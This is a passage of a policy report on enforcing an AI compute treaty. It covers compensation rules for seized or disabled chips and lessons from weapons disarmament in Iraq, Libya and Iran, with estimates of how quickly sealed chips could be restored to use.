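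The government committed the breach on a hidden cluster elsewhere. The treaty body acts against these 10,000 chips only to reduce the country's capacity, so the owner, tenant and bank are all innocent. If each received full compensation, the amounts would be roughly:

| | Disabled for six months | In custody for two years | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $40 million in lost income | $160 million in lost income | $60 million |
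| Tenant | $10 million for the lost bargain | $40 million for the lost bargain | $40 million for the lost bargain |
| Bank | Nothing extra, if the owner keeps paying | Nothing extra, if the owner keeps paying | $150 million |
| Total | $50 million | $200 million | $250 million |

If the chips are destroyed, total compensation can't exceed what the hardware was worth, so paying one claimant more leaves less for the others. The table assumes that the bank is paid first and the owner last. If the chips are held in custody, the owner shouldn't also be compensated for their fall in market value, because the chips would have lost that value in use anyway.

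At these rents, compensation for custody would exceed the value of the hardware after two and a half years. A treaty body that expected to hold the chips for longer would save money by buying them, or by destroying them and paying for the loss. Rents would probably fall as the chips aged, but the rules on compensation could still give a treaty body a financial reason to destroy the chips, which is the only measure it can't reverse.

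The bank's position is worse than the table suggests. After two years the hardware might be worth only $120 million, less than the loan. Normally the owner would have used the rent to pay down the debt by then. If compensation came late, the owner could run out of cash, and the bank might also be able to demand full repayment at once. In *United States v. Security Marine Credit Corp* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of Florida, 1991), a lender had sued for the full amount within hours of the start of forfeiture proceedings against a mortgaged boat. It argued that the proceedings had put the borrowers in default. A loan contract that allowed this could bankrupt the owner of the chips even if the treaty body meant to disable them for only a month.

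Delay also shifts money from the owner to the bank. Under the American rules in *28 CFR Part 9*, a lender's claim on forfeited property includes the unpaid loan and the interest on it until shortly before the decision. If the decision took a year, the bank's $150 million claim would grow to about $165 million.

Actual payments could differ greatly from those in the table. For disabled chips, an American court might award nothing, and a European court could follow the *Bosphorus* case. For chips in custody, the American government would probably owe rent, while a European one might owe nothing for a temporary restriction. An owner whose chips were destroyed would have a strong claim almost anywhere, except in cases of crime or war.

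If the tenant had trained the prohibited model, it would lose its $40 million, and the owner and the bank would have to prove their innocence. If the owner was guilty, the bank might still recover $150 million. That could weaken the penalty, because a company could mortgage its chips, move the cash abroad and then break the treaty with little of its own money at stake. Whoever paid the bank should therefore be able to pursue the owner's other assets.

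### Terms to agree in advance

A treaty could settle many of these questions before any breach, including who pays. The violator is the natural choice but may refuse, so each state could put down a deposit when it joins. A deposit of $1 billion would cover ten years of custody for the example cluster, but only about ten weeks for 500,000 chips at the same rate.

If the finding of a breach turned out to be wrong, compensation should come from the state that made the accusation or from the treaty body's budget. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council fund that budget, so at first the United States and China would pay any compensation that came from it.

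The treaty body could avoid arguments over what each chip was worth by paying a standard daily rate per H100-equivalent, tied to a published index of chip rents. In the example, $100 million a year comes to about $27 per chip per day. The treaty body would also need to know whom to pay, and the MIRI draft doesn't require its register to name a chip's owner, tenant or lender. Adding them would take little work.

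Owners could have a hearing before an independent panel within, say, ten days of any order to disable or remove their chips. The panel could correct mistakes about who owned the chips, release equipment that the order didn't cover and decide on compensation. It wouldn't need the power to restart a suspicious cluster immediately.

Members could also require new chip leases to suspend rent while a treaty order was in force, and forbid banks to declare a default for that reason alone. Lenders would charge more in countries that seemed likely to break the treaty. The higher rates would be unfair to some borrowers, but they would give local companies a reason to press their government to comply.

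Governments might prefer to make owners waive compensation in return for permission to run a large cluster. That would be legally risky in the United States. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. The 1998 chemical weapons law also forbids the government, when carrying out that law, to make anyone give up constitutional rights in exchange for a contract or benefit.

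Finally, members could agree that carrying out a treaty order does not breach the investment treaties between them. But they couldn't take away the rights of investors from countries that hadn't joined. A violator that surrendered chips belonging to a company from one of those countries might have to pay the company damages for obeying the order.

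## Iraq and Libya: dismantling a violator's weapons programme

No state has yet lost its AI chips for breaking a treaty, but Iraq and Libya both lost equipment from their secret weapons programmes. Iraq had just been defeated in a war and had little choice. Libya agreed to give up its equipment after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain.

Carlson (2022) reports in *IAEA safeguards* that the IAEA found Iraq in breach of its nuclear inspection agreement in 1991 and Libya in breach of its own in 2004. But neither country lost its equipment through the agency's ordinary penalties. Findlay (2015) concluded in *Proliferation Alert!* that no such case had followed the straightforward path in the IAEA's Statute.

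### The terms for Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the sites that produced them. It also had to place its nuclear-weapon material under the exclusive control of the IAEA, which would remove it from the country.

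"Rendering harmless" applied to items that stayed in Iraq but could no longer be used for the banned purpose. For example, Iraq converted 15,616 empty chemical munitions to conventional use, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A treaty body could apply the same formula to chips by shredding some, sending others abroad and locking the rest. The formula doesn't specify which items get which treatment, so someone has to decide case by case.

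Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. Inspectors had 45 days to draw up a plan, and another 45 to carry it out once the Council approved it. By June the Council had to confirm, in *Resolution 699* (1991), that the inspectors could continue after the deadline. They stayed until 1998 and returned for a few months before the invasion of 2003.

The resolution also gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. A ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. But any of the five permanent members could block that agreement indefinitely.

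### Who dismantled the programmes, and who paid

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. A special IAEA group, the Action Team, handled the nuclear programme. Both borrowed most of their specialists from governments. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the Action Team, estimates in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the team's inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting drivers, medics and other support staff. The inspectors sometimes needed unexpected skills, so they brought in a dam engineer to check a rumour that a dam was hiding nuclear construction, and military divers to search the Tigris for a secret reactor's cooling pipes.

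Destroying the chemical weapons took the most labour. About 100 experts from 23 countries spent two years overseeing the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of agents and 28,000 munitions, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. Iraqi workers did much of the demolition elsewhere.

Iraq eventually paid most of UNSCOM's costs. Until 1996, UNSCOM relied on donations from governments, matched by money from frozen Iraqi assets in the United States. It then received 0.8% of the revenue from oil that the UN allowed Iraq to sell, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM.

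In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim took stock. Its report, Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), gives these results:

| Programme | Destroyed, removed or otherwise accounted for | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles | Seven missiles made in Iraq, some warheads and fuel |
| Chemical | Over 88,000 munitions, over 600 tonnes of agents, about 4,000 tonnes of ingredients and 980 pieces of production equipment | 550 mustard shells, 500 bombs, and how much of the nerve agent VX Iraq had made |
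| Biological | The main production plant, about 60 pieces of equipment from other sites, and 22 tonnes of material for growing bacteria | The full extent of the programme |
| Nuclear | All known weapon-usable material, and the main sites | Some technical documents and details of foreign help |

The inspectors sometimes destroyed equipment too quickly. They expected the Council to end their mission within months, so they broke up centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium) before studying them. Kelley regrets that this erased the history of Iraq's rotor designs. When inspectors later asked about destroyed equipment, Iraqi officials replied that the inspectors should have known what they were destroying. A treaty body that shredded a hidden cluster on the first day could likewise lose logs showing what the chips had trained and serial numbers that could help trace the smugglers.

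### The dispute over Al Hakam

Al Hakam was a group of about 20 large buildings in the desert, 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Iraq built it in 1988 to make biological weapons, but told inspectors in 1991 that it was a civilian plant for producing animal feed. This was partly true by then, because Iraq had converted the plant before the first inspection, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). Iraq was using equipment that had made biological agents to produce yeast, or to try to produce it, and other machines to make a bacterial insecticide. The plant kept operating and expanded until 1995.

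Inspectors disagreed about whether the same equipment could produce biological weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that Jonathan Tucker, one of the inspectors, saw fermenters from several plants welded together with pipes of different sizes. They looked crude, but Tucker thought they were good enough to produce anthrax. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, noticed that the tanks were quite small for making animal feed. Yet an internal UNSCOM report in 1994 concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons. This infuriated some other inspectors, according to an account cited by CBW Events.

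Purchasing records did more than the equipment itself to establish that Iraq had produced biological agents. Foreign suppliers gave UNSCOM details of the equipment Iraq had bought and of its large orders of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over documents showing that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

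UNSCOM ordered the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. Iraqi workers demolished the site in just over a month under 20 supervisors from seven countries, according to the United Nations (1996). They blew up every building, and they damaged several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete. They left the roads so that inspectors could return to check that nobody was rebuilding the site.

UNSCOM treated other sites less severely:

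| Site | Role in the weapons programme | Destroyed | Left in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hakam | Main production plant, built for the purpose | All buildings and over 300 pieces of equipment | Furniture, air conditioners, chillers and some other dual-use items |
| Foot and mouth disease vaccine plant | Civilian plant that made botulinum toxin for a time | About 40 pieces of equipment | Buildings and other fermenters, under monitoring, with the ventilation disabled |
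| Agricultural research centre | Made aflatoxin, a poison from mould | Six pieces of equipment | Buildings, a centrifuge and incubators, under monitoring |
| Al Kindi vaccine company | Supplied fermenters to Al Hakam and trained its staff | Equipment it had supplied | The company itself, under monitoring |

UNSCOM mostly judged equipment by what Iraq had done with it, not by what it could do. At the vaccine plant, fermenters that had made toxin were scrapped, while the others were given numbered tags and inspected regularly. This let Iraq keep much of its civilian industry, but also left it with equipment that could make weapons. Amorim's panel warned that Iraq could still produce biological agents quickly and in volume.

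Under the same rule, the imaginary state would lose its 10,000 hidden chips and keep the other 500,000 under inspection. That would suit a penalty meant to restore compliance, but it would remove little of the state's computing capacity.

Past use is also harder to prove for chips. Iraq scrubbed its biological sites before the first inspectors arrived, but better laboratory methods later found its anthrax strain in old samples full of disinfectant. A chip keeps no such residue once an operator has wiped the machines around it. Inspectors would have to rely on purchase records, electricity use and the layout of the cluster. For instance, an owner who claimed only to be running small finished models would struggle to explain very fast connections between thousands of chips.

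### Obstruction, and the end of inspections

The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, but they often had to struggle to use it. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and left out tonnes of material that the inspectors soon found. In September 1991 they seized documents about the nuclear weapons programme from an office building, and Iraqi officials kept them in the car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. At least once, guards fired into the air. The Irish Times' *UN completes destruction of Iraqi germ warfare plant* reported that in June 1996 Iraq barred UNSCOM from some sensitive sites while Iraqi workers were demolishing Al Hakam.

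Some of Iraq's complaints had a basis. UNSCOM depended heavily on American staff and intelligence, and UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that it was not fully independent. Iraqi officials also argued that whatever they did, the inspectors would ask for more and the sanctions would continue. Kelley gives this argument some support, reporting that as late as 2003 the United States was pressing the Action Team to say publicly that there were unsettled issues.

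On 16 December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes in response to Iraq's obstruction. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) describes the strikes as the death of UNSCOM. Inspectors did not come back for almost four years.

A strike on a hidden data centre could have a similar result. If another state bombed the hidden cluster, it would destroy 10,000 chips, about 2% of the imaginary state's total. The imaginary state might respond by expelling the inspectors from the facilities that hold its other 500,000.

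### How complete the disarmament was

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly on the grounds that Iraq still had banned weapons. According to Kelley, the nuclear inspectors had found no sign of a renewed programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old munitions.

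UNMOVIC concluded in hindsight that the inspections had largely succeeded and that most of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate. Few governments believed those declarations, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors and apparently without complete records. Iraq was trying to hide the programmes, but the destruction also removed evidence that would later have proved the weapons were gone.

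A violator could make the same mistake with chips. If it shredded 10,000 undeclared chips to avoid a penalty and later admitted having had them, other states might suspect that it had only moved them. It would do better to bring the chips to inspectors and let them watch the shredding.

Missiles were the main exception to the good results. Resolution 687 let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so it still had missile engineers, factories and test sites. While the inspectors were away, it developed the Al Samoud 2, which flew as far as 183 kilometres in tests. A chip treaty that allows small clusters and limited training would have the same weakness, because the permitted activity would maintain the skills and equipment needed to exceed the limits.

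### How far Iraq resembles an AI violator

Iraq shows that a few hundred outsiders can dismantle a large weapons programme in a country that doesn't want them to. They dealt with 88,000 chemical munitions, almost nine times the number of items in a hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators. Many of the munitions were leaking or explosive, while accelerators are safe to handle.

Iraq accepted the inspectors only because it had lost a war, and sanctions and the threat of further bombing kept it under pressure. UNMOVIC thought such sweeping inspection powers were unlikely to be a model for the future. Forcing the United States or China to accept them would require a war between nuclear-armed states. A smaller state might be forced to accept them if both countries agreed, although the Security Council's support for UNSCOM weakened as its permanent members disagreed over Iraq.

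Ownership was also simpler in Iraq, because the weapons factories belonged to the state and UNSCOM did not have to deal with foreign cloud companies, tenants and banks. Resolution 687 also required governments to reject Iraqi claims over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. An AI treaty could hardly bar similar claims by innocent companies in other countries.

Iraq had difficulty replacing the equipment because most governments enforced an embargo. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers had to notify the UN of any sale of dual-use equipment. Inspectors checked each item when it entered the country and again after Iraq had installed it. A treaty body could track imported chips in the same way, and could compare the buyer's and seller's notifications to see whether one had reported fewer chips than the other.

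The biggest difference is time. When the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, most of the banned equipment was gone, and Kelley found that no significant nuclear work had resumed by the time they returned. If they had left behind 10,000 sealed H100s, Iraq could have broken the seals and finished a prohibited training run in about two days. Other states can tolerate a long gap in inspections if the equipment has been destroyed, but not if it is only in storage.

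### Libya's decision

Libya had been under UN sanctions since 1992 because it would not hand over two men suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland. In 1995 it decided to revive its nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and received a set of drawings for a nuclear weapon.

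The secret talks began in March 2003, the month of the invasion of Iraq. In October Western governments intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

Kelley believes that the invasion persuaded the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to abandon a programme that was failing anyway. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, gives more weight to the combination of diplomatic pressure and rewards. Libya had been trying to end its isolation for years and had surrendered the bombing suspects in 1999, so fear of an invasion can't be the whole explanation. The seized shipment can't have started the talks, though it would have made the programme much harder to deny.

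### Removing the equipment

American and British experts moved most of the equipment out of Libya within 80 days of the announcement:

| Date in 2004 | Cargo | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Weapon designs, uranium gas and the most sensitive equipment | Tennessee, by air | 25 tonnes |
| 6 March | Centrifuge parts, a uranium conversion plant, five Scud missiles and their launchers | United States, by sea | 500 or 1,000 tons |
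| 8 March | Unused reactor fuel, 80% enriched | Russia, by air | About 13 kilograms of uranium-235 |

The US Department of Energy (2004) said the January flight carried less than 5% of the total weight but described its cargo as the central ingredients of a nuclear weapons capability. Removing the most dangerous items first meant that Libya could do little with the rest if it changed its mind.

One of the two figures for the ship comes from the White House, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Sends Its Nuclear Arms Tools to U.S* (2004), and the other comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). According to the Bulletin, the cargo filled 55 truck trailers. The team returned to Libya on 1 March to finish packing, and the ship left five days later.

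The reactor fuel went back to Russia because Russia had supplied it in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors watched the packing, and the US Department of Energy paid for the removal, according to Hansard (2004). A third party could likewise pay to ship a violator's chips abroad.

Inspection took much less work in Libya than in Iraq because Libya cooperated. Two weapons specialists, one of them Kelley, visited about 20 locations in roughly 30 person-days. Libya suggested many of the sites, and the inspectors noticed that none was more than about 100 kilometres from the capital. They had no outside intelligence on what they might be missing.

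Some equipment and weapons did stay behind. The inspectors found that missile factories had furnaces that could have melted uranium for a bomb. The IAEA briefly listed the factories for inspection, then dropped them because they handled no nuclear material. Gaddafi also hid some chemical weapons. After he fell in 2011, the new government declared a stock of artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

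How much a state had to give up depended partly on how much other states trusted it. South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before inviting the IAEA in, kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection. Libya, which had never built a nuclear weapon, had to give up even a single cylinder of uranium gas. Kelley attributes the difference to political pressure from other states, since IAEA rules would have let Libya keep its material under inspection. Two violators with the same number of illegal chips might likewise have to give up different amounts unless the treaty fixed the amount in advance.

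### What Libya received, and what happened in 2011

Libya regained access to the world oil market and to Western companies. The UN had already lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the Pan Am bombing and agreed to compensate the victims' families. A year later the United States restored commercial air links and released $1.3 billion in frozen Libyan funds, according to Fox News. The United States resumed full diplomatic relations with Libya in 2006.

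Kelley recalls that Libya quickly stopped cooperating once the sanctions were gone, because it had achieved its goals. In November 2009 Gaddafi, who felt the rewards had been too small, delayed the last shipment of used reactor fuel to Russia by about a month.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, who sent the army against them. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO led a bombing campaign that helped the rebels win. The United States and Britain, with which Gaddafi had made the deal, took part in the bombing. The rebels captured and killed him in October.

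Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 agreement a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel a planned summit.

Western officials once presented Libya as proof that a state could give up its weapons and be welcomed back. After Gaddafi was overthrown and killed in 2011, Libya became the standard example of why a government should keep them. The example is weak, because Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003 and might not have built one by 2011. North Korea had also tested nuclear weapons twice before the uprising, so it had decided to build them without Libya's example. But a government deciding whether to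 disarm will give more weight to Gaddafi's death than to whether keeping the programme would have saved him.

### How far Libya resembles an AI violator

The Libyan case suggests that the logistics of removing chips would be manageable. Even by the lower estimate, the ship's cargo weighed as much as roughly 24,000 GB200 accelerators in their racks. Taking 97% of the hypothetical state's chips would mean moving four to eight times as much as the ship carried, a modest load for a large freighter. If the government cooperated, the removal could be finished in weeks.

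Getting a government to agree would be harder, because chips are worth much more to their owners than Libya's centrifuges were. The centrifuges earned nothing and kept the country under suspicion. At late November 2026 rental prices, the $1.3 billion that Libya recovered would equal about five years of income from 10,000 H100s, but only about five weeks of income from 500,000. Gaddafi also had no private owners to deal with.

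Libya could not easily replace what it lost, because it had bought almost everything from one illegal network that collapsed soon afterwards. A country that depends on smuggled chips could be in a similar position if the police broke up its suppliers. However, centrifuge smugglers had to have parts made specially, while chip smugglers only have to divert a product that factories make by the million.

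Libya's weapon drawings are the closest thing in either case to a trained AI model. The IAEA had no secure place to keep them, so they went to the United States and Britain after its inspectors had studied them for a day. They legally remain the IAEA's property. Libyan officials said that they had never used the drawings. Removing them could not prove that nobody had copied them, and a model file is much easier to copy than a box of papers.

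Libya also gave up its leverage early. It handed over nearly everything by March 2004, six months before the United States released the frozen funds, and the equipment went to the United States, the country Libya had most reason to fear. A violator that remembered the 2011 intervention in Libya would probably want to surrender its chips in batches, with a benefit for each one, and to store them in a neutral country. It might also want a promise that the other states would not attack it. A great power with its own nuclear weapons would need such a promise less, but it might still refuse to disarm first if it expected AI to decide the next war.

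## Iran: equipment kept in sealed storage

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for taking custody of a violator's equipment without destroying it. Under an agreement that took effect in January 2016, Iran disconnected about 13,000 centrifuges and stored them inside its own main enrichment plant, under international monitoring. It also gave up most of its enriched uranium and disabled the core of an unfinished reactor. The agreement later broke down, so we can compare how long each measure lasted.

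In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement, and from 2006 the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium. Iran ignored most of the Council's demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In July 2015 it accepted limits in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in return for relief from sanctions. Custody of Iran's equipment was therefore part of a bargain, and Iran reserved the right to stop complying if the sanctions came back.

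### What Iran stored, shipped out and disabled

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. Engineers link centrifuges in groups called cascades.

Iran agreed to cut its IR-1 centrifuges, the basic model, from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Most of the surplus came from the main plant at Natanz, where the number fell from over 16,000 to 5,060, as the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* reports. About 2,000 more came from Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran also stored about 1,300 centrifuges of more advanced types.

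All of this equipment went into Hall B of the Natanz plant. *Annex I*, posted by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, required Iran to store the pipework and electrical equipment as well as the centrifuges, and to let the IAEA monitor them continuously for 15 years. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and use electronic seals that reported their status.

Iran could take an IR-1 centrifuge out of storage only to replace a broken one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It withdrew 104 in one three-month period in 2020, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). Chips also break, so a treaty might need a similar rule for stored chips, but that would give the owner a legitimate reason to keep opening the storage site.

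The agreement treated uranium differently. Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. It had to dilute the rest or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) said Iran had shipped out 25,000 pounds, or more than 11 tonnes. Secretary of State John Kerry said in a speech quoted by Al-Monitor (2016) that the shipment went to Russia.

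The reactor at Arak was nearly complete, and its used fuel would have contained plutonium suitable for weapons. Iran removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete, but kept the vessel in the country. It agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would not normally produce weapon-grade plutonium. At Natanz, it disabled one cascade by removing the spinning rotors and injecting resin into the pipes. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, the day the sanctions relief began. Iran had up to another year to remove surplus machines from Fordow, and *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (2017) confirmed that it had met the deadline.

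### How Iran reversed the measures

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another 14 months while it pressed the remaining members for economic relief, then openly broke the limits one at a time.

Iran reinstalled its stored equipment quickly. On 8 September 2019 it gave notice that it would reinstall the piping for two cascades of 164 advanced centrifuges each, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). By 25 September inspectors had found Iranian technicians putting the centrifuges back, according to a second IAEA report of the same title (2019). Both cascades were in place by mid-November. FDD (2019), an American think tank that opposed the agreement, estimated that Iran's total enrichment capacity was then 36% above the permitted level.

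Inspectors watched this happen. A year later, the IAEA could still confirm that every centrifuge left in storage was under continuous monitoring. The seals allowed inspectors to detect that Iran was removing machines, but could not prevent it from doing so.

Iran later installed up to 1,044 IR-2m centrifuges, one of the advanced types, in the main plant at Natanz, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. That is close to the number it had stored.

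The uranium Iran had shipped to Russia stayed there, but Iran still had the centrifuges to make more. Its stockpile passed the agreement's limit on 1 July 2019, and by late August 2020 it had 2,105 kilograms, more than ten times the limit. By May 2025 it had about 6.6 tonnes enriched above 2%. This weighed less than the uranium it had shipped out, but some was enriched to 60%, much closer to weapons grade.

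The Arak core was the hardest to replace. In January 2019 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for it. But Iran had not resumed building the original design by September 2020, and the reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025. The cascade filled with resin was less of an obstacle because Iran could reuse the space, and by August 2020 it was preparing to install newer centrifuges there.

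| Measure | Equipment | What Iran needed to reverse it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in Iran | About 13,000 centrifuges | Pipework and technicians | Reinstallation of 328 machines was under way 17 days after notice |
| Shipped abroad or diluted | Over 11 tonnes of enriched uranium | More uranium and working centrifuges | Iran exceeded the limit tenfold within 14 months of first passing it |
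| Disabled permanently | Arak core vessel | A new core vessel | The reactor never operated |

### The loss of monitoring

In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the agreement, though it still allowed ordinary inspections of declared nuclear material. As a compromise, the IAEA's cameras kept recording at the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the agreement came back into force.

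This arrangement soon broke down. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) quotes the IAEA's complaint that Iran was preventing inspectors from servicing the equipment and replacing its storage media. Iran allowed most of this work in September 2021 but kept the inspectors out of a workshop at Karaj where, it said, a sabotage attack had destroyed some of the cameras. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed all its equipment for monitoring the agreement.

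Seals can't fully replace cameras. After Iran moved machines from Karaj to Natanz, the IAEA could tell from its intact seals that they were not running. But without camera recordings, it could not tell whether Iran had started making centrifuge parts in Isfahan, according to Crisis Group. Similarly, seals on 10,000 chips would not help inspectors detect another 10,000 that the violator had bought since.

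Iran was meanwhile building better centrifuges. In June 2024 it told the IAEA that it would install eight cascades of 174 IR-6s at Fordow within three to four weeks, according to Israel National News. They were to go in the wing that Iran had emptied under the agreement. By August 2024 Iran had about 16,900 centrifuges installed, nearly 10,600 of them advanced, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). The other 6,300 or so were IR-1s, only slightly more than the agreement had allowed. Iran had apparently left most of its old machines in storage, apart from those it used as spares, because it could make better ones.

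### The strikes and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack on 21 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

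Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran never let inspectors into the bombed sites.

UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025 through a procedure known as snapback. Under the 2015 agreement, a complaint from one participant led to a Security Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August, and Russia and China could not gather enough votes to continue the relief. Russia, China and Iran still dispute that the sanctions are valid. The United States had tried to start the same procedure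 in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the agreement.

Snapback could help overcome the veto in the MIRI draft. If a violator had recovered its chips on certain conditions and one Council member complained that it had broken those conditions, the custody order could resume automatically unless the whole Council agreed otherwise. The accused state could not block this, but a rival could trigger it with a false complaint. Other governments can reimpose sanctions without Iran's help, but someone would have to collect the chips from the violator's data centres or refuse their licences.

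The return of sanctions also contributed to Iran's decision to end the Cairo agreement. Iran ended it on 20 November 2025, after the IAEA's board asked for reports on the country's compliance with the restored Security Council resolutions. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped almost all of its remaining inspections.

### What inspectors can account for

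Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where equipment and material have been. If the record has a gap, they may need to find and measure everything again. By June 2026 the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge for the nuclear material at all of Iran's declared sites. It also said it could not restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

| Item | Last known position | What the IAEA knows now |
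|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Several tonnes in June 2025, including about 440 kilograms at 60% | It cannot verify the amount, form or location |
| Centrifuges | Inspectors saw installed machines until June 2025, but could not monitor production after February 2021 | It does not know how many exist or whether Iran is making more |
| New plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | It does not know the exact location or whether the plant contains nuclear material |
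| Bushehr power plant | Undamaged | Inspectors visited in the latest quarter |

Other evidence is reassuring, but inspectors have not been able to check any of it on the ground. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. That month Iran's foreign minister said that the uranium was under rubble and that the government had no plan to recover it. The IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan.

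The position had barely changed by November. In a report of 13 November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

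### Warning times for chips

Chips in sealed storage would give much less warning than Iran's centrifuges did. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, the warning would be only about two days. Iran needed more than two weeks to start reinstalling two cascades, and it would then have had to run them for months to make enough material for a bomb.

Centrifuges also need uranium. Under the agreement, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, so it would have had to start almost from the beginning even if it reconnected every machine. American officials estimated that the agreement's limits together lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Chips need only electricity, cooling and data, which a treaty body could not easily take away.

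If the chips were sent abroad, the violator could not quickly recover them by breaking the seals. The warning time would then depend on how soon it could get replacements. Iran could replace its uranium because it still had the means to produce it, and a state with its own chip factories could similarly replace its chips.

The same applies to chips that inspectors have permanently disabled. Arak's core vessel was large and custom-built, so losing it set Iran back by years. Chips are mass-produced. At the average smuggling rate since late 2022, based on Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers could bring 10,000 H100-equivalents into China in under three weeks. An embargo might slow them down, and disabling chips would give a long warning only if it did.

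Iran kept its advanced centrifuges in storage for three years and eight months before it began to reinstall them. Chips that lost 30% of their value a year would be worth only about 27% of their original price after that long. They could still perform as many operations as before, so the loss in value would hurt a commercial owner much more than a government that wanted to train a prohibited model.

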